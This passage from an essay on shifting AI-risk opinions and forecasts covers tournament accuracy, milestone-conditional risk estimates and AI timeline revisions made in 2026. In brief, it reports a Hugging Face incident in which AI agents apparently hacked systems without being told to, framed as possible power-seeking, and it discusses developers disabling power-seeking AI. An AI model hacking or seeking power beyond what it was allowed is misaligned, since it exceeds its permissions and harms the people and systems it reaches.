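He reached 10% partly by arguing with chatbots, whose estimates started at 1.5% and rose as he pressed them. He also noticed that forecasters in a 2023 study clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people should at least act as if the higher group were right. He expects some people to survive and wouldn't say how likely they are to rebuild, so his 10% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe. The gloomy tone of his February 13 essay is also poor evidence, since he later blamed it partly on a bad mood over his sick pet rabbit.

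### People who moved less, or the other way

Cal Newport does not seem to have changed his view of current AI methods or of AI risk. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he traced the fear of runaway AI to online groups devoted to extremely rational thinking. In September 2026, he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are "many, many key technical innovations away". He expects the AI companies to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments with a fairly ordinary technology.

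One reader objected that the best models had scored no more than 2% on a hard reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another replied that such tests measure knowledge in a controlled setting rather than raw intelligence. Newport didn't name a result that would change his mind, so readers can't settle whether the ARC-AGI-3 result should have changed it. He also wrote his essay before the biggest mathematical results of the autumn. Because Newport still doubts LLMs, we can't use him to test what happens to a person's fear when that doubt goes away.

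LeCun's view of AI risk hasn't changed much either. He was unworried both at the Munk Debate in June 2023 and in October 2026, although coding agents had become far more capable in between. His argument that AI will be safe relies on gradual progress and good engineering, so a better coding agent could change his mind about LLMs without undermining that argument.

Marcus's risk estimate rose to about 3% in July 2025 without a matching change in his view of the methods. He attributed the rise to the recklessness of powerful people, and that December he was still calling LLMs a dress rehearsal for AGI. A reader who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that he had become more confident in LLMs. His and LeCun's statements predate the results of November 2026, so they don't show how either man responded to those results.

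An estimate of AI risk can fall while AI improves. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a drop from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. The post distinguishes the danger AI poses to any civilization like ours from the danger to this one, given where we were in 2015 and where we are now. Someone could think that AI is very dangerous in general but that we have been lucky in how it has developed. Progress would lower their estimate if it came in a form they considered safer than they had feared.

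These few people can't show how common each pattern is. They are public writers, and those who change their minds dramatically are more likely to write about it or get invited onto a podcast.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Forecasters who write down probabilities in advance can't easily reinterpret their old views later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results from its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

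Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
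| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had also given much lower estimates of the risk from AI than the experts had. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't necessarily make them more likely to be right about its danger. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

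The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Neither group's tournament record is yet evidence that it is right about extinction.

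The accuracy scores mix AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so they could hide a link between being right about AI and fearing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on a 2023 project, leaves open how much people should trust whichever side turns out to be right about AI in 2030. Someone could forecast test scores perfectly without understanding what a superintelligence would want.

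Superforecasters had misjudged the speed of AI progress before. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2021 to 2023 experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters predicted AI scores on tests including MATH. Machine learning experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. In 2026 a different panel of superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than experts did, so superforecasters as a group may have corrected this error.

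### The coding and mathematics milestones

The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants is a stricter test because both sides said in advance how certain events would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues counted the mathematics milestone as met if, by 2030, people had prompted an AI system to find the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems.

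The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 meets this milestone because the problem is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. Under the rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the formal decision and would have to confirm that the key pieces came from the AI.

The coding milestone requires an AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before January 1, 2030. This is harder to judge because agents can write programs of that length, but "reliably" and "bug-free" allow almost no mistakes. In February 2026, Smith wrote that human engineers were still checking AI's code, and that its software would never be perfect but would be consistently much better than anything people could write. On a strict reading, AI could replace most programmers without meeting the milestone, so it is safer to count it as undecided.

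The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 under each answer. The last row is about a developer trying to disable or destroy its own AI, which cost at least $10 million, after the AI has sought power.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.75% |
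| AI reliably writes long, bug-free code | 0.12% | 0.12% | 25% | 16% |
| A developer tries to disable a power-seeking AI | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30% | 17.8% |

The skeptics had said that AI progress in coding or mathematics would not change their minds much. More surprisingly, the concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if AI solved a famous mathematical problem. These are medians of forecasts that took about ten minutes each, so the small drop may mean nothing, but neither group expected such a proof to make it more worried. If the skeptics' estimates have stayed low since November, that is consistent with what they said and is not a sign that they ignored the evidence.

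An attempt to disable a power-seeking AI would have raised both medians. The Hugging Face incident is relevant because the definition of power-seeking includes hacking without being told to. But the incident doesn't clearly meet the milestone. LeCun argues that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked. The milestone also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system itself, so shutting down one experiment might not count.

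Nobody has published new forecasts from these 22 people since November 2026. Asking them again would show whether they respond to evidence as they predicted.

### The timeline revisions of November 2026

The clearest recent changes of mind have been about timing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again and said they had become somewhat more confident because their models and evidence had improved.

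The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) made a much larger change. All the forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Until then, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. According to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026), the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

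It is unclear whether either group also changed its estimate of the risk. Expecting advanced AI sooner can raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk over the next few years, even if they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous it would be. Suppose a forecaster keeps the conditional risk (the risk if advanced AI is built) at 20%, but raises the chance of advanced AI by 2030 from 30% to 70%, and by 2100 from 90% to 95%. The total risk from AI built by 2030 rises from 6% to 14%, but the total risk from AI built by 2100 rises only from 18% to 19%. If the forecaster also thinks people will be less prepared for AI that comes early, the conditional risk should rise as well.

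The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all moved toward earlier dates. A forecaster who expects the next revision to go the same way should revise the forecast now. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight, so the pattern could easily be chance. Several more in the same direction would suggest that the group was reacting too slowly to the evidence.
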